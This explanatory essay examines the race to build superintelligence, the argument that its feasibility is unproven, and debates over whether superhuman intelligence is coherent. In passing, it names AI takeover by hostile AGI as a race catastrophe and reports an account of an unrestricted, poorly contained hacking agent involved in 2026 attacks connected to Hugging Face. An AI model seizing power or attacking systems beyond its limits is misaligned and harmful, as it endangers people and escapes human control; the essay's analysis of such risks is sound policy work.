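# The race to superintelligence and the argument that it rests on an unproven premise

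## The race to superintelligence and the argument that its goal is unproven

A handful of companies, and to a disputed degree the governments of the United States and China, are competing to build artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability. Supporters of the race expect the winner to gain enormous power and want their own side to have it. Many opponents think the technology is too dangerous to build in a hurry. Others argue that it makes little sense to accept the harms of racing towards such a machine when nobody has shown that it can be built. Versions of this argument, known as the argument from unproven feasibility, have been in print since at least 2023.

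### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, though definitions vary. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), defines it as AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field and can pursue complex goals by itself over long periods. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), requires that level only for most tasks. A single program that could diagnose patients, draft contracts, design bridges and do most other mental work as well as the leading people in each profession would meet the second definition. A chess program that beats every grandmaster meets neither, because it can only play chess.

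Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field that matters. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap could be as wide as the one between humans and field mice. A hypothetical example is a system that could work out in a week the physics and medicine that would otherwise take the world's specialists decades, and that was just as far ahead in law, strategy and persuasion.

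Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a company or state as racing to AGI when the wish to get there before others mainly drives its decisions about advanced AI. By this definition, a laboratory that cuts its safety tests short because it fears a rival will reach AGI first is racing, while one that hurries out a product because customers want it is only competing. A race also needs a finish line, which is why they say there is no such thing as a GDP race.

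They propose a decisive strategic advantage as the finish line, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. For example, a state could dictate terms to everyone if its AI could locate and destroy every other power's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, and stop any remaining missiles. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts worry about this, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence.

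### Who says that there is a race

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The U.S. government's July 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and says the United States and its allies must win it. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do.

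The language grew blunter in 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reproduces a Fox News interview in which President Donald Trump said, after visiting China in May, "We are leading China by a lot." Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". They also quote Trump, who by mid-September was proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

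These statements are good evidence that powerful people describe the situation as a race, but weaker evidence that it is one in the strict sense. Trump's slogan does not specify an end point, and winning "AI" could mean little more than selling the most AI. Talk of a race is also useful for other purposes. OpenAI, for example, has cited competition with China as a reason to oppose particular regulations, such as rules on the use of copyrighted material. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI had begun, and in 2026 they and Rendall wrote that China did not yet appear bent on one. Some people in the competition also talk about more than speed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expects superintelligence soon and has urged leaders not to hand society over to it.

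### "Super intelligence" as an official name for AI

Since September 2026, "super intelligence" has also been the US government's term for AI of every kind. On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in government use. Trump calls the new term more accurate, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. In November, a reporter asked the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might have caused a failure that had stopped flights nationwide. Mullin answered, "We call it 'SI' around here" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super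 Intelligence' Matter?*). In early December, some agencies were still writing "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

The "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" takes its name from this usage. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in May to start government talks on AI. After their September summit in Washington, the White House announced the Dialogue, which is to cover the technology's risks and benefits and was due to meet next by November. It also announced a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count.

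The White House said that both sides had agreed to the new term. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for coordination on the safety risks of "artificial intelligence" when the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The article does not mention the Dialogue.

Under the official American renaming, any chatbot counts as superintelligence, so superintelligence already exists and the question of its feasibility is trivial. The argument that superintelligence has not been shown to be feasible concerns the older sense of the word, AI far beyond the best humans.

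### What racing assumes

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the view that a country should race. The first is that building AGI, or something comparably powerful, will soon be technically feasible. Much of the confidence about this comes from company leaders. Altman has said that OpenAI knows how to build AGI as people have traditionally understood it, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has estimated that human-level AI is three to five years away.

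The next assumption is that whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will hold a decisive strategic advantage. On this view, AGI would automate most or all labour. Large groups of AGI systems working together would then speed up science and the economy, and a country far ahead in both would soon be far ahead militarily. Some proponents add recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. If each round goes faster than the last, the result is an intelligence explosion, which could turn a small initial lead into an enormous one.

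The remaining two assumptions are political. One is that it matters a great deal who holds the advantage; the usual fear is that an authoritarian state would use it to make its domination permanent. The other is that somebody else is already racing or soon will be, which is the reason to hurry.

With all four in place, the situation has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with payoffs whose exact values don't matter, only their order. If neither side races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side gets more by racing, whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 0), so both race and get 2 each instead of 3.

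The 4 and the 0 stand for holding a decisive advantage and for living at the mercy of someone who does. Both depend on the first assumption. If AI of the required power can't be reached in the relevant years, racing alone doesn't bring a decisive advantage, and restraint no longer carries the penalty that made it look foolish. A company or country that sped up might still gain sales or ordinary military strength, but those gains would have to be weighed like any others.

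Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reject racing, but unlike proponents of the argument from unproven feasibility, they assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence is feasible. Their objections concern the costs of racing, the decisive advantage it is supposed to bring, and the claim that rivals are bound to race.

### The argument in four premises

Few of its holders set the argument out formally. Reconstructed, it runs as follows.

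1. **Cost.** Racing imposes large costs and risks.
2. **Dependence.** Those costs are worth bearing only if superintelligence is buildable soon enough for being first to matter.
3. **Unproven feasibility.** Nobody has shown that superintelligence is buildable.
4. **Burden of proof.** Nobody should bear large costs for a goal that nobody has shown to be attainable.

Conclusion: racing to superintelligence is misguided.

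Premise 3 is the only premise about what machines can do. Someone who thinks superintelligence is possible, or even fairly likely, could accept it, because thinking something likely is different from having shown it. The conclusion also depends on premise 4, a rule about how to act under uncertainty that no discovery in computer science could establish. Premise 2 is needed because a defender of the race could otherwise answer that the spending pays for itself in better software and new medicines, whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

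Premise 1 looks like the safe one, but a sceptic has to be careful about which harms to include in it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe that a race makes more likely, where a catastrophe means at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. One is takeover by an AGI with goals hostile to human interests. Anyone who argues that such machines may be impossible cannot also give that danger full weight. Other catastrophes on the list could happen even if AGI is impossible. A state that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage might start a preventive war, even if the belief is false. Rapid deployment of less capable AI could also disrupt one institution after another until they can no longer cope.

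### How its holders put it

The boldest recent statement of this argument is *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, published in September 2026 by the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport. Employees of Anthropic had just said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport replied that nobody knows how to create such machines: "We don't even know if they're possible." If they are, he argues, building them will still require many key innovations. Most leading AI systems are built around large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict text. Newport denies that scaling these models, by making them larger and adding data and computing power, will produce superintelligence. He regards the idea that they will become superintelligent by improving themselves as a futurist trope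 from the 1960s that lets people avoid technical detail.

Newport asserts these things more than he argues for them, and the "fairy tale" of the title goes further than the text, where he says only that nobody knows. El Louadi (2025), a management scholar at the University of Tunis, makes a fuller case for premise 3 in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. El Louadi disputes the claim that superintelligence will soon destroy humanity or make it obsolete, but the evidence also bears on whether superintelligence is feasible. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine clever enough to design a cleverer one, which would design a cleverer one still, and so on. El Louadi writes that sixty years later there is no recorded instance of this. Attempts to make AI improve itself gave modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. Human researchers conceived every major advance in model design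 between 2023 and 2025. Performance rose smoothly with computing power across more than six orders of magnitude, without the bend in the curve that a runaway process would produce.

El Louadi adds that progress was getting more expensive. Annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

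The exam figures show little, because scores on a test with a maximum of 100 have to rise more slowly as they approach it. The sixty-year record is also a weak test of Good's claim that a runaway follows if a machine surpasses its designers at designing machines. No such machine existed during those sixty years, so the lack of an explosion doesn't count against his claim, though it does count against predictions that such a machine was about to be built. A smooth curve is compatible with superintelligence too, since a steady climb can pass the human level without any sudden bend.

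El Louadi's strongest point, about human authorship, has also become outdated the fastest. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that AI coding agents had become crucial to AI engineering, and that this was arguably an early stage of the feedback Good had in mind.

O'Shaughnessy (2023) had expressed the doubt more cautiously in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. It said that the future existence of superintelligence "can neither be conclusively proven nor disproven". People infer it from assumptions, chiefly that a recent trend in machine learning will continue. O'Shaughnessy thought several of those assumptions were questionable, and added that even a trend that could technically continue might become unaffordable.

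Some of the supporting detail is out of date. The commentary cites self-driving cars as a huge investment that has yet to pay off, but Newport, who is skeptical of the industry's claims, now lists cars that drive themselves through crowded cities among the most impressive AI systems. O'Shaughnessy expected companies to struggle with rising costs, which have so far kept rising. The remark about proof still holds, but it creates a problem for the argument. If the standard is conclusive proof, premise 3 is true almost by default, but so is the claim that nobody has shown superintelligence to be impossible to build. The argument then depends almost entirely on premise 4.

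Newport's main example of the harm done by the race is a set of hacking attacks in the summer of 2026 that involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. By Newport's account, OpenAI took an ordinary LLM-powered agent, gave it dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran many copies in a poorly contained environment, all to make progress on a hacking test that it saw as a milestone towards superintelligence. Newport compares this to putting a fleet of experimental cars on a motorway in the hope that one wins a navigation contest before it crashes.

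The harm does not depend on whether superintelligence is possible, so it is the right kind of harm to support premise 1. It is less certain that the race to superintelligence caused it. Newport admits that OpenAI's planned public share offering may have created pressure for a good score, and bases the other explanation on conversations with unnamed people close to the companies. A firm with no interest in superintelligence might have run the same test for the same score. In any case, Newport proposes only to rein in a few companies, and says this means neither giving up AI research nor ceding the lead to China.

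*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in December 2025 by James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, focuses more on who gains from belief in superintelligence than on what machines can do. O'Sullivan argues that the inevitability of superintelligence is "manufactured" by decisions about money, attention and prestige. Since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades, and the date keeps moving. It stays close enough to justify huge investment now and far enough away to postpone any reckoning. Talk of an arms race with China then makes restraint look unpatriotic. Private investors keep the profits from any breakthroughs, but if none come, the public is left with the sunk costs of energy-hungry data centres and an industrial policy designed around them.

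This argument is against inevitability, and something can be feasible without being inevitable. O'Sullivan's complaint that society could choose otherwise is most pressing if the companies might succeed. A forecast also isn't false just because executives profit from it. O'Sullivan in effect says as much by insisting that the case for democratic control does not depend on whether AGI arrives. The essay does offer something close to premise 4. O'Sullivan writes that nobody yet understands what kind of systems the industry is building, and that this uncertainty makes it "reckless" to put public money and attention into one speculative path. This objection is to relying on a single path, so it would not apply to a government that funded several approaches to AI, even if one of them aimed at superintelligence.

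O'Shaughnessy asked in 2023 whether poorly understood ideas about superintelligence were being used to justify policies with serious downsides. One example was American restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, a measure for winning the race that belief in an imminent superintelligence could push to extremes. The other was a proposal to slow the race by requiring companies to get a government licence before training advanced AI. Applied evenly, a demand for proof therefore weakens the case of people who want to hold superintelligence back as well as people who want to build it first. El Louadi accepts this but directs the demand mainly at the safety camp, arguing that fear of speculative disasters draws money and attention away from harms already visible, such as lost jobs, biased systems and the concentration of computing power in four firms.

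### Four grades of feasibility

These writers doubt different things. "Feasible" can mean at least four things, each more demanding than the last, and the meaning of "unproven" depends on which one is intended.

| Grade | What "unproven" claims at this grade | Something that fails at this grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coherent as an idea | Nobody has shown that the description makes sense | A largest prime number |
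| 2. Possible under physical law | Nobody has shown that nature permits such a thing | A perpetual-motion machine |
| 3. Reachable by known methods | Nobody has shown that existing techniques, taken further, lead to it | A crewed voyage to another star |
| 4. Reachable within the years over which the race is run | Nobody has shown that it will come while being first still matters | A tunnel under the Bering Strait by next summer |

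Success at any grade implies success at all the earlier ones, so a working superintelligence built next year would settle all four. Failure at any grade rules out the later ones. If the idea is incoherent, superintelligence is physically impossible and will never arrive. Doubt about the fourth grade does not affect the first three, since someone can be sure that superintelligence is physically possible and still think it is a century away.

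Newport's statement that nobody knows whether such machines are possible belongs to the second grade, or perhaps the first. The next claim, that nobody has any idea how to create them, belongs to the third, as does the denial that scaling will be enough. Newport makes these claims within a few lines of each other, but answering one does not answer the others. El Louadi's evidence about levelling-off and human authorship concerns known methods as they stood in 2025. O'Shaughnessy separates what is technically possible from what companies can keep paying for, which is roughly the line between the third and fourth grades.

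O'Sullivan's point about the moving deadline concerns the fourth grade. But O'Sullivan also speaks well of projects that treat intelligence as embodied and tied to particular settings, rather than as the usual abstract capacity to optimise across all domains. If that view is right, it is not obvious what having far more intelligence in every field would mean, so the problem starts at the first grade.

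The race depends on the fourth grade, since its supporters assume that the technology is coming *soon*. Premise 2 of the argument includes the same condition. The sceptics' premise 3 is safest here, because there are only forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose estimates gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. The survey reports informed opinion about something short of superintelligence and doesn't demonstrate when superintelligence will arrive.

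Premise 4, however, is hardest to defend at this grade. It seems reasonable to ask for some sign that a thing is physically possible before spending hundreds of billions on it. But almost no ambitious research project, even among those that succeeded, had proof at the outset that it would be finished in time. A sceptic who argues from the fourth grade therefore needs a weaker rule than premise 4, one that specifies how probable success must be, and by what date, before a given cost is worth bearing.

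## What intelligence beyond the human level would mean

The first of the four grades is coherence. If the idea of superintelligence were incoherent, nobody could build it, and the matter would be settled. Several writers come close to arguing that it is incoherent, because they hold that intelligence is not a single quantity.

### Many kinds of intelligence

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the best-known version of the argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website, The Technium. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. People picture intelligence as a single scale like loudness, he writes, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius at the loud end and AI about to become louder still. But nobody has evidence for ranking animals such as parrots, octopuses, blue whales and gorillas from least to most intelligent.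 A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is worse than us at much else. Kelly predicts a great variety of artificial minds, many of them ahead of us in some respects but none in all.

Kelly's conclusion that superhuman intelligence is a meaningless idea doesn't fit well with his prediction that no single machine will do everything better than we do. The prediction can be true or false only if doing everything better than we do makes sense. Kelly also admits that he could be wrong and puts the probability of some kind of AI singularity above zero, which he couldn't do if the idea were meaningless. His claim is really an empirical one, that engineering trade-offs will stop any one machine from surpassing us at everything.

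*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a paper from Stellenbosch University, starts from similar facts about animals but is more careful. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have different capacities that suit different lives, and an extra capacity can be a burden if it uses energy or brings in more information than the animal can process. The paper accepts that a being with superlative capacities in every dimension is logically possible, but questions whether it would be much use, because its calculations could take so long that a solution to climate change, for instance, would come too late. A useful machine would be more limited, but would exceed humans in the capacities the problem required. The paper's criticism that enthusiasts rarely specify those capacities is fair.

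The psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander debated the idea of superintelligence in the autumn of 2026. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, objected to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to dull humans, smart humans, AI and finally an all-knowing superintelligence. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will pass humans at some point. He thinks his case needs no further philosophical argument.

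One can rank the models in a series without a theory of intelligence, because a later model can generally do what its predecessors did and more. Comparing a model with a person is harder, because each may be good at things the other is bad at. Alexander replies that abilities tend to rise together. Psychologists call the factor that links a person's scores on different mental tests *g*, and researchers have found something like it in rats and primates. He adds that across generations of AI, the systems that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in either.

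Pinker had already dismissed *g* as irrelevant to AI in a 2022 essay, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Pinker compared *g* to the overall score that a consumer magazine gives a car. Cars with better engines tend to have better sound systems too, but this doesn't help an engineer work out how to build a supervehicle. The idea of a machine that leads in every ability is coherent whichever man is right, though such a machine is more likely if abilities rise together.

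In the same essay, Pinker conceded that one could define superintelligence and even recognise it, but denied that this made it physically possible. He compared it to Superman's powers, which anyone can imagine but no real body has. Aaronson replied that being able to recognise a thing is what he means by coherence, so the argument had moved to whether such a thing can exist. Pinker's doubt had therefore moved from the first of the four grades to the second.

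Pinker answered that the word still did not correspond to any single phenomenon. Aaronson then imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears of a device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, keeping a calendar and doing difficult sums. The sceptic could fairly object that nothing in the world combines those abilities. That would have been a good reason to expect the device to be difficult to build, but a poor argument against the idea of a computer.

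Other critics object to the word "intelligence" itself. The philosopher Tim Crane, whom Arnold (2026) interviewed for *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, says that calling a thought or action intelligent is an evaluation, much like calling it moral or rational. On his account, intelligence has no hidden nature to discover and no scale running from a bacterium to a famous philosopher, so there is no superintelligence. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026), Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, likewise compares intelligence to beauty and virtue. He adds that no clear test separates superintelligent systems from present ones, so he thinks a ban on building them is unworkable.

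One reader commented under the essay, "What's this got to do with anything?", and asked whether Kaplan denied that the technology was getting better at programming, writing and mathematics. That is roughly the right reply to Crane too. People judge one surgeon better than another without any science of surgical excellence, and anyone who dislikes the word "intelligent" can ask instead whether a machine diagnoses more patients correctly. Kaplan's point about the missing test is about vagueness. Some people are tall even though no exact height makes a person tall. Vagueness does cause trouble for anyone who has to set an exact threshold, such as a legislator or the judge of a race.

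### Order without amounts

Even if minds could be ranked, the ranking wouldn't make intelligence a quantity. Brock (2026) explains this in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which scratches which. Topaz, corundum and diamond are one step apart, but corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum. IQ scores also give a position, relative to a reference group, so a person who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of one who scores 70. Brock relies on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it consist of smaller ones, as with length. Michell complained that psychologists had assigned numbers without first checking for this.

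Nobody has defined equal steps of intelligence, which undermines some of the industry's own claims. Brock quotes Altman's statement that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it, and another about the value of "linearly increasing intelligence". Both statements depend on equal steps. But a machine could rank above every human even if intelligence could only be ranked and not measured, just as diamond scratches topaz however much harder it is.

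The word "greatly" in the definition of superintelligence is awkward because it sounds like an amount. We can avoid needing a unit of intelligence by measuring each task in its own units, such as hours taken to find a flaw in a program or patients misdiagnosed per thousand. A machine is greatly better at diagnosis if it makes one mistake where the best doctors make fifty.

Some people in the industry would still like a single number for intelligence. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic that perplexity is an excellent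 research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit on AI (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). One drawback is that the proposed figure describes a model before the second stage of its training, when it learns to solve science problems and write code.

Perplexity is even less suited to comparing machines with people. Humans aren't particularly good at predicting text, as Pinker remarked in Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). A machine could therefore far outperform every human on this measure without being superintelligent.

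### Better at every task on a list

Intelligence beyond the human level can also be defined without a common scale. Many AI researchers expect systems that Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes as far more capable than the most capable humans "at virtually every cognitive task". Applying such a definition means listing tasks and comparing AI and human performance on each.

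Here is an invented example with three systems and four tasks, each with a score out of 100.

| | Diagnosing illness | Proving theorems | Drafting contracts | Translating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 90 | 92 | 88 |
| System B | 80 | 40 | 85 | 60 |
| System C | 60 | 75 | 50 | 80 |

A beats B on every task, so A is better than B however intelligence is defined. B and C can't be ranked this way, because B is the better doctor and lawyer while C is the better mathematician and translator. Their averages are also equal, at 66.25. Counting diagnosis double puts B ahead by 69 to 65, while counting proofs double puts C ahead by 68 to 61. The ranking therefore depends on the weights, and the table gives no basis for choosing them.

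But A also beats C on every task, so it stays ahead of both B and C however the tasks are weighted. This answers Kelly's challenge about the animals, because one can say that a third creature outdoes both a parrot and an octopus at every task without knowing which of the two is smarter. Likewise, if B and C are human experts, one can say that A surpasses both without settling which expert is smarter.

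Superintelligence is usually defined by comparing the machine with the best human in each field, which is a harder test than beating any one person. In the table, A would still beat an imaginary expert with B's scores in medicine and law and C's in mathematics and translation, though by a smaller margin.

Choosing the tasks and deciding how finely to divide them still requires judgement. Translation, for example, could count as one task or as thousands, one for each pair of languages. "Nearly every" also allows exceptions. If a machine were hopeless at comforting the bereaved, people could disagree about whether that mattered. And tasks such as giving wise advice have no agreed scoring. So there will be borderline cases, but a machine that was far ahead on almost any list people drew up would not be one of them.

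### The "no free lunch" theorem

Kelly's claim about trade-offs has a mathematical counterpart. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published their "no free lunch" theorems, which *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) uses to argue that no AI could be truly general. Some critics go further and infer that superintelligence is impossible.

The theorem compares methods of searching a finite set of possible answers, where a problem gives each answer a score. A method tries answers one at a time, without repeats, and may use the scores so far to choose the next one. Averaged over every possible way of assigning scores, with each given the same weight, any two methods do equally well after the same number of tries.

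Suppose there are three drawers, and each either has a coin in it or doesn't, which makes eight possible arrangements. Anyone who opens two drawers will find at least one coin in six of the eight arrangements, however cleverly they use what they saw in the first drawer to choose the second. This is because, across all eight arrangements, the contents of one drawer are no guide to the contents of another.

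Suppose, though, that in the actual world the first two drawers always match. Then only four arrangements are possible. Opening the first and second drawers turns up a coin in two of the four arrangements, while opening the first and third turns one up in three of the four, so a method that uses the pattern does better than one that ignores it.

The real world is full of patterns. Tomorrow's weather resembles today's, and chemically similar drugs often have similar effects. But the theorem averages over all possible problems with equal weight, and most of those have no pattern, so experience doesn't help anyone solve them. By that average, a doctor does no better than random guessing, and a human does no better than a lizard. Since humans plainly outperform lizards on many real problems, the theorem can't be what prevents a machine from outperforming humans on them. It does rule out a system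 that beats all others on that average, but superintelligence in the ordinary sense doesn't require that. *AI Must Embrace Specialization* itself recommends a "superhuman" intelligence and objects only to calling it general.

Kelly's version does not depend on the theorem. He writes that a machine that does everything will lose to specialised ones, as a Swiss army knife loses to proper tools. He may well be right, but a superintelligence only has to outperform humans. It could lose to a chess engine and still qualify, and if it needed to win a game of chess, it could run the engine. Trade-offs also constrain a design only when it is close to its limits. A design further from them can improve in several ways at once, as cars have become both faster and safer. How close human brains are to those limits is a question of biology and physics, not of how intelligence is defined.

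### A universal measure

Pinker wrote in 2022 that no logician had ever set out what general intelligence would ideally consist of. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter had offered exactly that fifteen years earlier, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their agent can be anything that acts in an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. They define its intelligence as

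Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could generate and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.

The weights fall quickly as complexity rises. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million, so a perfect result in the 10-bit environment counts as much as perfect results in 1,024 of the 20-bit environments. The "no free lunch" result also doesn't apply to the measure, because the weights are unequal. Environments with simple patterns count the most, so an agent that finds patterns gets a higher total.

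This formula gives "more intelligent than" an exact meaning for people, animals and machines. But no program can compute K for every environment, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, had to approximate the measure to build a practical test. The result also depends on the programming language used to write the shortest program. The formula leaves out the time and computing power an agent uses, so a machine that needed a million years for each decision could score near the top.

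The weighting is the hardest part of Legg and Hutter's measure to defend. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the idea of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the justification for the weights, which is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. A murder trial or a hospital ward would take an immensely long program to generate, so skill in either adds almost nothing to the score. A machine could outscore every human by mastering simple puzzles and still be useless as a lawyer. Legg and Hutter show that a single scale of intelligence makes sense, but not that a high position on theirs would bring the abilities people hope for or fear.

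### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms that superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Four test cases show how well each form fits the definition by tasks.

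A chess engine is too narrow to count as superintelligent, but a large bundle of such programs might not be. Pinker expects no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets". Suppose that one company owned the best gadget for every task, along with a program that sent each job to the right one. The bundle would satisfy a definition based on tasks. It would also satisfy Bostrom's 2006 definition, quoted in the Stellenbosch paper, which allows an ensemble of networked computers. Kelly observes that no single machine beats an average person at every physical feat, although machines as a class beat everyone, but this distinction makes little difference to someone who owns the whole class.

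A large company outperforms any single human across a wide range of tasks, but few people would call it superintelligent. It can design an airliner, which no individual could, and hire the best people in each field. However, it is no better than its best employee at work that can't be divided, such as having the one idea that a proof needs. Bostrom avoids the problem by requiring a collective superintelligence to far outperform every existing system, including companies. A definition of superintelligence as "better than humans" therefore needs to specify whether the humans are working alone or in organisations.

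The remaining case is a thousand copies of one expert, each running at a hundred times human speed. Together they do 100,000 years of expert work in a calendar year. A problem that would take the original expert ten years takes one copy about five weeks. If the work could be divided perfectly among all the copies, which is rarely possible, they would finish in under an hour. At first they fall short on breadth, because a thousand copies of a cardiologist know no more law than one. But a copy could complete seven years of professional training in less than four weeks, and different copies could learn different professions. If the expert were a quick enough learner, the group would soon be far ahead of any human on most tasks where time matters.

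In 2022, Aaronson used the example of a faster Einstein to show that superintelligence is a coherent idea, since a faster Einstein is no more contradictory than the real one. An AI that said whatever Einstein would have said, but thought a thousand times faster, would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. With thousands of copies of it, plus sped-up versions of other great minds, there would be little intellectual work left for the original humans.

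One of Pinker's two replies was that speed is no substitute for quality, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra component of a theory doubles the number of candidates, searching 100,000 times faster allows only sixteen more components. Aaronson answered that his imaginary Einstein has the speed in addition to Einstein's gift for finding shortcuts through the possibilities.

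Pinker also replies, as does Kelly, that experiments take time. Cells grow at their own rate, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. If half of a drug project is spent waiting for cells and patients, even instantaneous thinking can only halve its length. This is a good argument against expecting science as a whole to speed up a thousandfold, but the fast experts would still be superhuman. The argument applies much less to mathematics and software, where there is little to wait for.

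Quality is the hardest form to define. Aaronson suggests a being that exceeds the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. One way to make this more concrete is to identify tasks on which extra time and extra people don't help, just as no number of dogs would learn calculus in any number of years. But nobody can list many of these tasks in advance. Humans may also have no way to recognise superior wisdom, though they can recognise the answers to some problems they could never have solved, such as a proof that a computer can check.

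### What a race would need

Intelligence beyond the human level could coherently mean outperforming people across a long list of human tasks, and it could also mean minds that are faster or more numerous, although whether anyone can build any of these is still an open question. Two other definitions have serious problems. One treats intelligence as a quantity that a laboratory could keep doubling, but nobody has found a unit for it. The other requires a mind to be better than every rival across all possible problems, counted equally, which the "no free lunch" theorem rules out.

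A decisive strategic advantage requires superiority only in the tasks that bring power over rivals, such as breaking into computer networks, designing weapons, planning military operations and improving AI itself. A system that led in those tasks but was bad at others, such as writing novels, would not be superintelligent by the usual definition, though it could still be worth racing for. So the race could still have a goal even if Kelly is right that no machine will ever do everything better than we do.

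Even an AI that outperformed the best individual human in each field might not provide a decisive advantage in the race, because that advantage would have to be over whole states, each with thousands of specialists and AI systems of its own.

The critics' point that intelligence has many dimensions does make the finish line hard to define. Suppose an American company leads in hacking and AI research, and a Chinese one in robotics and weapons design. Like systems B and C, neither is ahead overall. Each could announce that it had reached superintelligence first, and there might be no fact about which was right. A race in the strict sense is possible only if one competitor can pull ahead on all the tasks that count, or if a lead in one of them, most plausibly AI research, soon brings a lead in the rest.

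## Whether such intelligence is possible in principle

Some machines that are easy to imagine, such as perpetual-motion machines, are physically impossible. The usual argument that superintelligence isn't one of them begins with the existence of human minds, which shows that matter can be intelligent. If brains work by ordinary physics, a machine that does what a brain does should also be physically possible. Brains evolved under limits that machines don't share, so a machine that does much better should be possible too.

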